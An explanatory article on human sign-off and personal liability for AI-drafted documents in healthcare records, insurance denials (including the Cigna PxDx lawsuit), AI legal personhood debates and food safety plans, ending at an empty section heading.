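# Human sign-off and personal liability for AI-generated claims in medicine, food safety and permitting

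## What does a signature on a machine's output mean?

Human sign-off, or attestation, is a named person's formal statement that they reviewed a document, approved it or take responsibility for it. Doctors sign medical notes, food manufacturers sign the written plans that identify hazards in their products, and applicants and officials sign the papers behind building and environmental permits. AI systems now draft all these kinds of documents, but lawmakers and regulators have mostly kept the human signature, and the person who signs (the signer) may have to answer for errors in the text. This may make the documents more accurate, because people check what they put their names to, or it may mainly settle in advance whom to blame. To tell which, it helps to know first what a signature asserts and who can face a lawsuit, a disciplinary hearing or a prosecution over it.

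In 2025 a healthy London man in his twenties got a letter inviting him to a diabetic eye screening, though he did not have diabetes. *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) reported that the invitation probably came from a summary that an AI tool named Annie had written for his medical record. Anima Health's Annie processes documents that arrive at a general practice and suggests codes and a summary for each. The man had recently gone to hospital with severe tonsillitis. Annie's summary left out the tonsillitis and recorded chest pain, "likely angina due to coronary artery disease" and type 2 diabetes, along with drugs and doses. It also gave a false address for the hospital, 456 Care Road, Health City.

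A human was supposed to review every such summary before it was filed, and someone did review this one. According to Matthew Noble, a National Health Service (NHS) spokesperson, a medical summariser at the practice spotted the mistake and began a corrected version, but got distracted and saved the original. Noble called it a "one-off case of human error". Another NHS employee told Nolan that such mistakes are "fairly inevitable" when the tool's summaries are completely wrong. The harm was limited to an evening's worry and a needless appointment because a nurse asked the man about his diabetes at a routine blood test the next day. A doctor who acted on the angina entry could have done much more harm.

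### Four things a signer may be asserting

By saving a file, the summariser made a machine's suggestion part of a patient's history on a human's authority, as a signature would have done. The save could have had any of four meanings.

The first meaning is authorship, which would have been false here because Annie wrote the text. The second is review, meaning that the signer has read and checked the text, as the summariser had. The third is approval for use, which the summariser gave to a text they already knew to be false by saving the wrong file. The last is acceptance of responsibility for any errors. By calling the mistake "human error", Noble put the responsibility on the summariser, or at least on the practice, although Annie had introduced the false claim of diabetes.

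In ordinary office life, too, a signature can have one of these meanings without the others. A department head approves reports without reading them, and a reviewer checks only the arithmetic. AI drafting changes the link between authorship and review. A doctor who writes their own note was in the room and has to recall what the patient said, so writing the note involves a fair amount of checking. When software writes the note, checking becomes a separate job that someone can skip, and the signature doesn't show whether they did.

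Some clinicians seem to skip checking AI-written notes, or to do it badly. Healthwatch England, the statutory patient watchdog, has collected reports of errors by AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and write the note. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* describes a scribe that replaced a prescribed drug with one that had a similar name, and a summary that left out a consultant's instruction about getting a repeat prescription for migraine. Patients were often the ones who noticed. These complaints can't be used to calculate an error rate, but by the time a patient finds such a mistake in a letter or record, the clinician has already failed to catch it.

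### How one US rule makes signers say what they mean

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addressed electronic signatures in the 1990s, when the companies it regulates were moving from paper to electronic records. Its final rule, 21 CFR Part 11, appeared in the Federal Register (1997). Under eCFR's *§ 11.50 Signature manifestations*, a signed electronic record must show the signer's printed name, the date and time of signing, and the meaning of the signature, "such as review, approval, responsibility, or authorship". All of this must be visible whenever the record is displayed or printed.

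Other clauses in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (2024) require each electronic signature to be unique to one person, and nobody may reuse it or reassign it to someone else. The organisation must verify the person's identity before issuing the signature. Unless the signature relies on biometrics such as a fingerprint, it needs at least two components, typically a user code and a password, and the organisation must ensure that nobody can use a colleague's signature without a second person's help. The signature must also be linked to its record so that nobody can cut it out and paste it onto another record by ordinary means. The organisation must keep written policies that hold people accountable for what they do under their signatures.

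Part 11 applies to records that FDA rules require, many of them the records of drug and device makers, so it does not govern an ordinary hospital note or a building permit. It also can't make signers read what they sign, and someone who selects "review" without opening the file has still met every technical requirement. But the company then has a record that a specific person claimed to have reviewed the file at a specific minute, and an inspector or a court can later find that claim false. That record has some value, especially now that companies use AI to write their documents, as in the case behind the FDA's letter to the firm Purolea.

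### Why a model cannot sign

Software can easily put a name, a time stamp and the word "approved" at the foot of a page. That would not count as the software's own signature under Part 11, which defines an electronic signature as symbols that an individual executes, adopts or authorises as the legally binding equivalent of their handwritten signature. A more serious problem is that a model faces no consequences if the statement it signs is false.

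A model has no legal personality, the capacity to hold legal rights and duties, so an injured patient cannot sue it. It also has no licence. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has advised that only humans are licensed to practise medicine, according to MultiState's *California’s Newsom Signs 8 AI Bills and Vetoes 3 Others*, and a new state law, AB 489, forbids generative AI to imply that its advice comes from a licensed person. A model owns nothing, so it could not pay damages, and nobody can discipline it as a board disciplines a nurse. Its developer can retrain or withdraw it, but the developer bears the cost.

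If an AI system were itself responsible for its output, it would be unclear what counts as "the system". *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) raises the case of a language model that a company copies and runs as many instances at once, where it is unclear which of them holds the duties. It is also unclear whose obligations survive if a developer merges two models. A rule that ties every signature to one individual depends on answers to such questions, which are obvious for humans but not for AI systems.

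### Proposals to make AI a legal person

Legislators could grant AI systems the legal personality they now lack. Corporations, ships and municipalities already have it, and on the dominant theory, anything to which the law gives rights or duties is a legal person, as Liebman (2026) explains in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) uses the same precedent to argue that uncertainty about machine consciousness is irrelevant, since corporations hold legal status without being conscious. The European Parliament raised the idea of "electronic personhood" for autonomous systems in 2017, as *Algorithmic Criminal Liability in Greenwashing* (2025) recounts. Liebman sets out both an ethical case, based on the chance that AI systems have experiences that matter, and a pragmatic one. The pragmatic case is that direct liability would at least give victims someone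 to sue when the harm is hard to attribute to any human, as it may be because AI decisions can be opaque and can even run against what the developers intended.

The usual objection to holding an AI system itself liable is that the victim would collect nothing. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* calls an AI person without assets of its own "judgment-proof", meaning that a court can find for the claimant but there is no money to collect. A legislature could let AI systems own property, and Liebman thinks civil liability would probably require it, but the system's owner would then decide how much to put in. *Operational Agency* (2026) therefore objects that an AI "person" would become a liability shield for the people who build and deploy it, and proposes that courts trace fault back to the humans whose choices the system carries out. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) adds that anyone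 who needs a separate legal entity for an AI system could use a company, under rules that have bound corporate owners for decades. The comparison with companies also matters for sign-off, because a company has long been a legal person but under Part 11 can still sign a record only through an individual.

Some US states have banned legal personhood for AI, including Idaho in 2022. The Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024) bars courts, the legislature and other state bodies with rulemaking or adjudicating powers from granting or recognising it. The Utah text defines personhood as legal rights and obligations, so an AI there can have neither, even though the state hosts a pilot in which an AI renews prescriptions. Tennessee followed in April 2026 with a law that excludes AI, software and any type of machine from the meaning of "person" in the state code, according to FastDemocracy. AI Frontiers'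 *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* counts North Dakota as a fourth ban, but Liebman points out that legislators there removed the prohibition before passing the bill and left only a general definition of "person".

Sponsors of bills to ban AI personhood have given several reasons, some of them religious. The sponsor of an Ohio bill wants to stop people from pleading "it wasn't me, the AI did it", as Evans (2025) paraphrases it in *What’s in Ohio’s proposal banning AI personhood*. Critics of such bills mostly accept that aim. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) objects to the bills' permanence and argues that an expiry date or a scientific review clause would protect against blame-shifting just as well. Pope Leo XIV made a moral version of the sponsors' argument to AI scientists at the Vatican on October 30, 2026. He warned that personhood for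 machines risks obscuring human responsibility and leaving people who suffer harm "to confront a faceless entity" (quoted in Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development*). People harmed by a large hospital or software company can face the same problem, which is one reason to want a named signer.

### The routes by which someone answers

Since the machine can't be held responsible, the question is which person or organisation can be, and by what route. In a hypothetical, worse version of the London case, a doctor signs an AI summary that lists angina, a colleague relies on it to prescribe a heart drug, and the patient collapses.

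The patient's most likely claim is negligence, which means causing harm by failing to take the care that a reasonable person in that position would take. A court judges a doctor's conduct against the standard of care, which is the level of care and skill expected of a competent professional. The patient would have to show that a competent doctor would have caught the false entry, and that the entry led to the injury. An organisation can also be negligent itself, for instance by installing a tool it knew to be unreliable.

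Under strict liability, the claimant, or the prosecutor in some regulatory offences, must prove only that the harm or violation happened and that the defendant falls under the rule. They need not prove carelessness or intent. An employer's liability for its staff, called vicarious liability, is strict for the employer. If an employee is negligent in the course of the job, the employer pays even if its own managers did nothing wrong. In the example, the patient can sue the hospital for the doctor's mistake.

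Product liability makes the maker or seller of a defective product responsible for the harm it causes. Whether software that writes text counts as a "product" is still disputed. eWeek's *UK Doctors Could Face Claims Over NHS AI Errors* reports that MPS, a defence organisation for UK doctors, wants AI tools to count as products under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, so that patients could more easily bring claims against the developer. One of MPS's examples is a tool that recommends too high a dose of warfarin, a blood thinner. MPS has an obvious interest in moving claims away from its members, though its argument could still be right.

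The other two routes do not need an injured patient to bring a claim. In professional discipline, a licensing body can warn, restrict, suspend or strike off a practitioner for poor conduct. This applies only to licence holders, so it would not cover a summariser who is not a registered clinician. A criminal penalty is a fine or imprisonment after a prosecution by the state. It usually requires proof of a guilty state of mind, such as knowing that a signed statement was false, but strict liability offences do not require this proof.

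Individual liability means that the signer can personally face damages, discipline or punishment. It exists mainly to deter careless signing and to ensure that a particular person must explain what they did. It is less effective at compensating people who are harmed, because few signers could pay a large award without insurance or an employer's help.

Institutional liability falls on the employer, the body that deployed the tool or the AI developer. Its most obvious purpose is to compensate people who are harmed, since organisations have insurance and assets. It also deters poor choices of software and workload, and obliges the party that made those choices to explain them.

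Deterrence works only if worried signers check more carefully, and two habits work against this. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss whatever the machine did not flag. Not every failed review comes from such misplaced trust. The London summariser noticed the error but lost track of it when distracted. Diffusion of responsibility is the tendency of each person to do less when others, or a machine, share the task. An auditor raised a concern of this sort with a firm that wrote to BioPharm International for advice. The firm's documents often listed the names and titles of up to ten reviewers but did not show who had checked what.

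## What must a clinician sign when AI drafts or decides?

US law has no general rule on who signs off on AI output in medicine. A clinician's obligations depend on the document's purpose. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and some disabled Americans, requires signatures on records because it pays claims based on those records. California regulates AI-written messages because patients may not know that software wrote them, and more than a dozen states regulate insurers' refusals of coverage because a refusal can stop treatment. Legislators and agencies wrote these rules separately. Some require a signature, some a review, and some reserve the decision itself to a clinician.

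### Visit notes

When an AI scribe drafts a consultation note, the clinician who treated the patient signs it. For Medicare patients, the rule is in the manual that contractors use to check claims, which the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) revised in May 2024. Under CMS's *Medical Review Policies for Signature Requirements* (2024), a treating physician who signs a scribed note affirms that it "adequately documents the care provided". The scribe does not have to sign. The manual does not mention AI scribes, but a CMS fact sheet dated July 2025 covers software. According to LeadingAge's *CMS Clarifies Medicare Signature Requirements*, a physician or other practitioner must sign any record that someone else has transcribed, "including artificial intelligence or dictation software".

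A note could arguably "adequately document" a visit, by showing that it took place and what it was for, while giving the wrong dose of a drug. The manual also defines a handwritten signature as a sign of "knowledge, approval, acceptance, or obligation", and the "or" leaves unclear which of these a given signer means. CMS explicitly requires review in other cases. A doctor who relies on a medical student's note must "review and verify" it, according to CMS's *Complying with Medicare Signature Requirements* (2024), and a doctor who uses a rubber stamp because of a disability thereby certifies that they have reviewed the document. The manual has no such wording for a doctor who signs a scribed note with a pen or a password.

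A Medicare signature lets a claims reviewer identify who was responsible for the care and settle doubts about whether a record is genuine. The reviewer must disregard a missing signature if no statute, regulation or coverage policy requires one and the reviewer doesn't need it to establish who wrote the document. If a required signature is missing, the clinician can often provide a signed attestation later. CMS offers optional wording for this, in which the clinician declares the information "true, accurate and complete to the best of my knowledge" and accepts that falsifying it may bring administrative, civil or criminal liability. Clinicians therefore make the CMS manual's fullest statement of accuracy only when there is a problem with the ordinary signature. Only the author of an entry may attest to it, and the suggested wording refers to notations "that I made", which is awkward for a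 note that software composed.

NHS England is more explicit about checking. It published guidance on ambient scribes (its term for these tools) in April 2026 (Digital Health, *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes*, 2026). NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* makes the user "responsible and accountable for the accuracy" of what goes into the record. Users must check the notes every time, soon enough afterwards for "a meaningful review", and correct any mistakes before the text enters the record. If the scribe has also translated the consultation, someone who understands the language may need to check the translation.

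NHS England also suggests ending letters with a line disclosing that an AI scribe helped to write the letter and that a professional who "takes responsibility for the content" has checked it. With that line, the signer accepts responsibility for the letter without claiming to have written every word. Including it is good practice but not required. A companion document for managers, NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, tells organisations to make sure users review and approve outputs before anyone acts on them, and lists automation bias among the risks to reduce.

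### Radiology reports

Hospitals that treat Medicare patients must meet federal conditions of participation. One of these, 42 CFR 482.26, requires radiologists and other practitioners who perform radiology services to sign the reports of their own interpretations. Separate federal rules require each mammography report to name the physician who interpreted the images.

A radiologist signs a report as the person who interpreted the scan, meaning the person who judged what the image shows. If software drafts the findings, the signature is still accurate only if the radiologist has looked at the scan and formed a view. A radiologist who reads the draft carefully but never opens the images has not interpreted the scan. A missing signature also has different consequences here than on a visit note. CMS reminds its contractors that conditions of participation are not conditions of payment, so an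 unsigned report threatens the hospital's standing with Medicare more directly than it threatens the fee.

### Messages to patients

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 3030* (2024) has applied since January 2025 to health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write or speak to patients about their clinical information. Each message must carry a disclaimer that AI generated it and clear instructions for reaching a human. The disclaimer goes at the top of a letter or email, stays on screen throughout an online chat, and comes at both the start and end of an audio message. The law does not cover messages about appointments or bills.

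None of this applies if a licensed or certified provider has "read and reviewed" the message. In August 2024, the Medical Board of California (2024) listed this exemption among the bill's recent amendments. Two years later, the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) summarised the section as existing law.

The exemption gives clinics a reason to have someone read the drafts, since most would presumably rather send a message without a warning label. But nobody has to sign, date or log the reading, and the reader doesn't have to be the patient's own doctor or open the patient's record. The patient also loses the notice that might have prompted a second look, and in the NHS complaints about AI scribes, patients often found the mistakes. If nobody read the message, the clinic has broken the law and the Medical Board can act against a physician responsible, but the message looks the same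 whether or not someone read it.

Medicare requires a signature on a scribed note and only implies that the signer must read it, while California requires a reading but no signature. A signature rule is easy to enforce because an auditor can see at once whether a note is signed, and a records system can refuse to file an unsigned one. But a clinician can sign without checking anything. A review rule addresses the checking directly, but reading leaves no trace unless the software records what the reviewer opened, for how long, and what they changed. A regulator who wants to know that someone checked a document therefore needs both rules, plus a record that links the signature to the review.

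### Therapy

Illinois went further in August 2025 with the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act. Licensed therapists there may use AI for administrative tasks such as scheduling, and for supporting tasks such as keeping notes, if they remain fully responsible for the output. The client must consent in writing before the tool records or transcribes a session. A therapist must review and approve any AI-generated treatment plan or recommendation before using it. The state can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation.

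The Illinois law also prohibits some uses of AI even with a clinician's signature. AI may not make independent therapeutic decisions or conduct therapeutic conversations with clients, so a therapist can't make a chatbot session legal by approving the transcript afterwards. The Medicare and California rules, by contrast, allow almost any AI-written text once a clinician has signed or read it.

### What medical boards expect of the physician

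State medical boards license doctors and have no authority over software, so they address AI through the conduct of the doctor who uses it. In April 2024, their national body, the Federation of State Medical Boards, adopted a policy stating that a doctor who chooses to use AI accepts responsibility for responding appropriately to its recommendations. A doctor who follows a recommendation should also be ready to explain why. The policy is advice to the boards, each of which applies its own state's law.

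Requiring doctors to give reasons is a stronger test than requiring a signature, because a doctor who approved a note or treatment suggestion without reading it could still sign but would have no reasons to give. The policy's assumption that physicians choose whether to use AI is weaker. Many doctors are employees, and the employer may have bought the AI scribe, built it into the records system and shortened appointments because of it. Whether a court would also hold the doctor liable for malpractice is a separate question from what a board expects.

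### Refusals of insurance cover

In the examples so far, AI drafts something that a clinician then adopts. Health insurers can use software more directly in the decision, to assess whether a treatment is "medically necessary" and so whether the plan will pay. When the result is a refusal, a doctor employed by the insurer, usually called a medical director, then approves it.

California has the most detailed rule on what that doctor must do. Its Health and Safety Code already allowed only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues involved, to refuse care on grounds of medical necessity. Senate Bill 1120, which AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024) reproduces as enacted, kept that wording and banned AI, algorithms and other software from denying, delaying or modifying care on those grounds. It also requires the professional to decide "by reviewing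 and considering" the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's medical history where applicable, and the patient's individual circumstances.

The older text specified who decides, and the addition specifies what that person has to review, so an investigator can ask a doctor which records were on the screen. The section also requires any written refusal sent to the treating doctor to include the name of the professional responsible and a direct telephone number or extension. This identifies the decision-maker as a signature would, with the advantage that the treating doctor can call to dispute the decision. However, the section's penalties apply to the health plan, not to the doctor named in the refusal.

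Other states have followed with laws of varying strictness. Alabama, Colorado, Georgia, Illinois, Iowa, Utah and Washington passed laws on AI in coverage decisions in 2026, according to RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026), and joined California, Texas, Arizona, Nebraska, Connecticut and Maryland. The Washington, Iowa and Alabama laws were in force by October 2026. The Colorado, Georgia and Utah laws take effect on January 1, 2027, and the Illinois law takes effect a year later.

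The differences in wording affect what sign-off requires. Alabama prohibits decisions by AI alone and requires insurers to disclose when they use it, according to Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026). A ban on decisions by AI alone is the easiest kind of rule to satisfy with a click, although Alabama also expects each decision to reflect the patient's own circumstances. Arizona's law, in force since July 2026, requires a medical director to use "independent medical judgement" and not to rely solely on any other source's recommendation, according to Arizona State Law Journal's *Can AI Replace Doctors* (2026). This standard concerns the director's state of mind, which is hard to prove or disprove. Washington's law is closer to California's. PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions* reports that human reviewers in Washington must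 evaluate each patient's clinical history, among other things. Maryland requires insurers to report every quarter whether they used AI in making adverse decisions, according to the American Medical Association.

These state insurance laws generally do not apply to health plans that employers fund themselves, because a federal statute, the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), governs those plans. An executive order of December 2025 is also meant to override most state regulation of AI, according to KFF Health News' *Red and Blue States Alike Want To Limit AI in Insurance*, but states continued to legislate through 2026.

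### The Cigna batch denials

The best-known dispute over sign-off in American medicine predates most of these laws. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna were rejecting claims without reading them. Cigna used a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". If Cigna's coverage policy did not list the diagnosis code on a claim as a reason for the procedure, PxDx flagged the claim and a medical director signed the denial. The medical director was in the same position as someone approving a language model's output, although PxDx is simple matching by the standards of current AI and Cigna (2025) denies in its answer to a lawsuit that it is even an "algorithm".

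Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. Their *Third Amended Complaint* (2024) alleges that Cigna let its doctors "sign off on the denials in batches" while its policies promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. It alleges over 300,000 denials in two months, a figure also given in Hilton's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, and an average of 1.2 seconds per claim. That comes to about 100 hours of doctors' time. The average doesn't show that anyone looked at each claim, because a doctor who spent one minute approving a batch of fifty denials without opening any of them would produce the same figure.

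In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), where each side set out its case, Cigna calls the 1.2 seconds inaccurate and describes PxDx as a way to speed up approvals and to send doubtful claims to medical directors "for their review and sign-off". It also argues that its doctors could work quickly because they relied on coverage policies that already reflected the medical evidence. This is a fair point for some claims. If a policy covers a test for five diagnoses and the claim lists a sixth, a doctor needs little time to see the mismatch, but would need longer to find out whether the clinic had typed the wrong code or this patient had an unusual reason for the test.

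Cigna says the directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and "other basic information submitted with the claim", a list that doesn't mention medical history. During the years the lawsuit covers, the California code required a licensed physician to make the decision but did not specify what the physician had to review, so Cigna could argue that a quick look at the codes counted as a physician's decision. The same process would be harder to defend under the text SB 1120 added, at least for plans California regulates.

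About 80 percent of the denials that patients appealed were overturned, according to Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023). This suggests that a closer review would have reversed many denials, but the figure isn't an error rate for all of them, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal and, as Cigna points out, an appeal often brings in information that the first reviewer did not have.

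Judge Dale Drozd of the federal court in Sacramento ruled on Cigna's motion to dismiss on March 31, 2025. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a legal wrong. Drozd dismissed three of the six plaintiffs. He also threw out the claim for unpaid benefits because, Courthouse News reported, the patients had not identified terms in their plans that entitled them to the money. He allowed a claim under California's unfair competition law to go ahead, along with the claim that Cigna breached its fiduciary duty under ERISA, meaning its duty to run the plan faithfully for the members. On the fiduciary claim, Drozd considered whether Cigna could treat an automated result as a medical director's decision because a medical director "pushes the button". He wrote that this reading "conflicts with the plain language of the plan". So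 if the allegations are true, a doctor's sign-off was not enough by itself to make the automated result a doctor's decision.

No court has yet determined how long the doctors spent. Another plaintiff left the case in August 2026 under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), leaving two, only one of whom still has a claim under California law. By then, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and lawyers had begun questioning its witnesses under oath. In the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the parties agreed that the plaintiffs would file their request to proceed as a class action by October 29, 2026, and Cigna would respond by January 11, 2027. Earlier orders had set the trial for November 30, 2027. A similar case against Cigna is under way in Connecticut.

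The California suit names two Cigna companies as defendants but none of the doctors whose signatures made the denials possible. The patients chose to sue the organisation that designed the process and had the money. The doctors' conduct still matters as evidence, because the claims against Cigna depend largely on what the doctors did before they signed.

### Time, source data and the right to refuse

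None of the rules described here sets a minimum time per item or a maximum number of items per hour. NHS England's "meaningful review" comes closest, but the clinician and the employer judge what that means. A minimum time would be a crude fix, since a reviewer could leave the page open without reading it. But without any figure, an employer can set a workload too heavy for proper checking and still require a signature on every item.

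Reviewers also need a source to check the AI's output against. A clinician who was in the room can compare a scribe's note with their own memory, but that fades over a full day of appointments. The recording would be better evidence, but NHS England allows organisations to delete both the recording and the transcript once a professional has signed off the summary, unless they need them to monitor the tool. If a patient disputes the note a month later, there may be nothing left to compare it with. NHS England's guidance for managers includes whether users can review the transcript among the questions to ask suppliers, so buyers can't assume they can. SB 1120 is better on this point because it names the information that a reviewing doctor must consider. It also lets the insurer ask the treating provider only for what is "reasonably necessary" to decide, which protects privacy but leaves the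 insurer to judge how much its own doctor needs to see.

The rules have the least detail on refusal. NHS patients can object to an ambient scribe, and clinicians may judge one unsuitable, for instance in a highly sensitive conversation. Arizona's medical directors must use independent judgement. None of these provisions protects an employed clinician who declines to sign because there was no time to check, or who signs only forty of the four hundred items the employer expected in a shift. In an American clinic, a doctor who leaves an AI-drafted note unsigned may also cost the employer the Medicare payment for the visit.

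## Who signs for an AI-written food safety plan?

A doctor who signs a medical note can compare it with memory because it records something that has already happened. A food safety plan is mostly about the future. It lists what could make a product dangerous and what the factory will do about it in every batch. If an AI system drafted the plan, someone needs to check the science, and someone needs to make sure that this particular factory will do what the text describes. Under US law, these can be two different people, and only one of them has to sign.

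### A plan for pickled peppers

Suppose a small company sells sliced peppers in sealed jars of vinegar brine. Its food safety plan starts with a hazard analysis, which lists the biological, chemical and physical hazards that could realistically hurt someone who eats the peppers. For each hazard, the company judges how bad the illness or injury would be and how likely it would be without preventive measures. The list might include chips of glass, and it certainly should include *Clostridium botulinum*. The spores of this soil bacterium can survive boiling and then grow in a sealed jar without oxygen, where they produce the toxin that causes botulism. Botulism can kill, so the company needs a way to control this hazard.

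Here the control is acid, because the bacterium can't grow in food that is acidic enough. The step where workers add the brine becomes a critical control point, meaning a step at which the company can prevent a hazard or reduce it to an acceptable level. That step needs a critical limit, a measurable value that separates safe from unsafe. Under eCFR's *Current Good Manufacturing Practice, Hazard Analysis, and Risk-Based Preventive Controls* (2015), the federal rules for most food other than meat and poultry, usually known as Part 117, foods that rely on acidity for safety must stay at a pH of 4.6 or below. (Lower pH means more acid.)

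The next part of the plan is monitoring, which might require a worker to take three jars from each batch, blend the contents, measure the pH and record the reading, the time and their initials. The plan also has to cover what happens if the meter shows 4.8, which would probably be to hold the batch and find out what went wrong. One person calibrates the meter, and another reviews the completed records. If a customer falls ill months later, those records are most of the evidence an investigator has.

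A chatbot can write all of this quickly, and most of it would probably be right. But suppose the draft tells the worker to test the brine just after filling the jar. The brine's pH would be well under 4.6 while the middle of a thick slice of pepper was still above it. Part 117 defines acidified food by its "equilibrium pH", which is the pH once the acid has spread evenly through the food. The instruction would look sensible, and every monitoring record would show a pass. To catch the mistake, a reviewer would have to know that the acid takes time to spread into the pepper, which the document doesn't mention.

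### What the signatures promise

US Department of Agriculture rules require meat and poultry plants to have a hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP) plan whenever their hazard analysis finds a hazard that is reasonably likely to occur. Under eCFR's *Hazard Analysis and HACCP Plan* (Title 9, section 417.2), the "responsible establishment individual" must sign and date the plan to show that the establishment "accepts and will implement" it. The company needs a new signature whenever it changes the plan, and at least once a year when it reassesses it.

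Of the four things a signature can mean, this one means approval, plus a commitment to act. The signer speaks for the company and doesn't claim to have written the plan or checked its science. A separate section, 417.7, allows only someone who has completed a course in HACCP to develop the plan, but that person need not be an employee or the signer. If the company fails to develop and implement a plan that meets the rules, the government may treat its products as "adulterated", which in food law covers food made under unacceptable conditions as well as contaminated food.

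Part 117 separates the two roles more clearly. A "preventive controls qualified individual" must prepare the food safety plan or oversee its preparation. This person must have completed training equivalent to a curriculum that the FDA recognises, or have learned as much on the job. The rule defines a qualified individual as "a person" with the necessary education, training or experience, so an AI system can't fill the role.

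The qualified individual's work continues after the plan is finished. They do or oversee three more tasks. They validate the controls by gathering scientific evidence that they will work, reanalyze the whole plan at least every three years, and review the monitoring records, normally within seven working days. In the pepper factory, reviewing the records means checking the pH readings for each batch and what the workers did about any bad ones.

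The qualified individual doesn't have to sign the food safety plan. eCFR's *Additional requirements applying to the food safety plan* requires the facility's "owner, operator, or agent in charge" to sign and date the plan on completion and after any modification. Unlike the meat and poultry rule, this provision doesn't specify what the signature means. The FDA's Part 11 requires electronic signers to state what their signature means, but Part 117 exempts most of its required records from that rule.

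So the owner of the pepper company can properly sign the plan without knowing what equilibrium pH is, as long as a qualified individual oversaw it. That individual may be an outside consultant who can't make anyone test a jar. The owner accepts the plan on the company's behalf, and the consultant's involvement is supposed to guarantee competence. A company can meet both requirements with a plan that contains a serious mistake, because neither person certifies that every statement in it is true.

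A food safety plan can consider the right hazard and still be wrong, as in a 2025 case described by Penn State Food Safety (2025). The FDA sent a warning letter to a maker of ready-to-eat food whose written hazard analysis had considered *Listeria monocytogenes*, a bacterium that can persist in factories for years. The company had relied on its general sanitation procedures and decided that the hazard did not need its own preventive control. FDA inspectors found the bacterium on two swabs from the production area, and these matched samples from patients. The case doesn't involve AI, but an AI draft could easily contain the same reasoning, and it would read like a considered judgement.

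### Where the checks are thin

Part 117 sets no minimum amount of involvement for someone to "oversee" a plan's preparation. A qualified individual who rewrites an AI draft line by line has clearly done so, but someone who typed the prompt and skimmed the result could argue that they did too.

Validation is a better safeguard because it requires evidence from outside the draft. The pepper company has to show that its recipe brings the peppers down to pH 4.6. It must do this before it puts the plan into effect or, if it needs to run the process to find out, usually within 90 days of starting production. That would probably expose the mistake about testing the brine. However, companies don't have to validate their allergen or sanitation controls, so if an AI draft leaves a shared slicer out of the cleaning procedure, the company has one fewer chance to notice.

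A business that averages under $1 million a year in food sales, adjusted for inflation, can skip the full plan and the qualified individual and instead submit attestations to the FDA every two years. It can attest either that it has identified the hazards in its food, is implementing controls and is monitoring them, or that it complies with state, local or other applicable food safety law. The first attestation is closer to vouching for facts than anything the signer of a full plan has to state, and the companies that make it are the least likely to employ anyone who could spot a chatbot's mistake.

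Signing the plan adds little to the legal exposure an owner already has. Operating a facility in breach of the preventive controls rules is a prohibited act, and under the *Park* doctrine executives can be prosecuted for violations they had the authority to prevent, whether or not they signed anything.

EU Regulation 852/2004, which is still part of UK law, makes the food business operator responsible for procedures based on HACCP principles and for training the people who develop them, but it doesn't require a named person to sign the plan. In the UK, the FSA Science Council, which advises the Food Standards Agency, recommends that where AI is involved, the owners of safety processes be human, "explicitly identified and competent for that role", and that AI not replace human judgement at HACCP decision points. Companies have no legal duty to follow this advice, but if they did, the named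 owner of a process would also have to understand it, which Part 117 doesn't require of the person who signs the plan.

### How food companies use AI now

Ferguson's *Insights on Artificial Intelligence Use in Food Safety* (*Food Safety Magazine*, June/July 2026) reported a survey of 141 people, more than half of them food safety or quality specialists. Forty-one percent said their organisation used AI in food safety or manufacturing. That figure probably understates use among the respondents, because several who answered no described using chatbots themselves to research regulations or format documents. It also can't be applied to the whole industry, because the respondents were a small group spread over several continents, and people with something to say about AI may have been more likely to answer.

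Respondents mostly used general chatbots such as ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini for writing. They described drafting HACCP plans and operating procedures, getting help with hazard analysis and looking up the law. One used AI "like a member of the HACCP team. In fact, the only member." If that person is a qualified individual who checks the output carefully, a US company could be within the rules. Otherwise, no competent person has properly checked the plan, but the owner's signature would look the same.

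About 71 percent of respondents felt they could trust AI's answers, although many added that they checked them first. About two-thirds of those who answered a question on measurable improvements had seen some, nearly all of them time savings. Ferguson found little hard evidence that AI had made food safer. More worrying than any of the percentages, one respondent described companies that let AI do hazard analysis where the staff "does not understand the subject or why the controls are established". Such a company might have a better-written plan than before but nobody on site who could defend it.

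Ferguson's byline is a kind of sign-off, and he is unusually frank about how he produced the column. Near the end, he discloses that the draft was written by Perplexity, an AI chatbot that relies heavily on web search. The whole article took less than an hour over breakfast in a hotel lobby. Ferguson says he always has to verify the facts because the tool still makes errors and misinterprets data.

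*Welcome to the Machine*, by Minsk, Dona and colleagues, noted that the FDA had not issued any AI-specific food safety regulations by mid-2025. People in the industry have been proposing their own limits. Gaddam, who runs technical services for a supplement manufacturer, argues in *AI in Food Safety and GMP Systems* that AI should not make final decisions on hazard analysis, preventive controls or product release. Gaddam also says a draft needs a reviewer who knows the factory. A procedure may contain an odd clause because something went wrong years ago or because one customer insisted on it. An AI system asked to tidy the text may not have that history and could remove the clause.

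### Tests of ChatGPT on food safety documents

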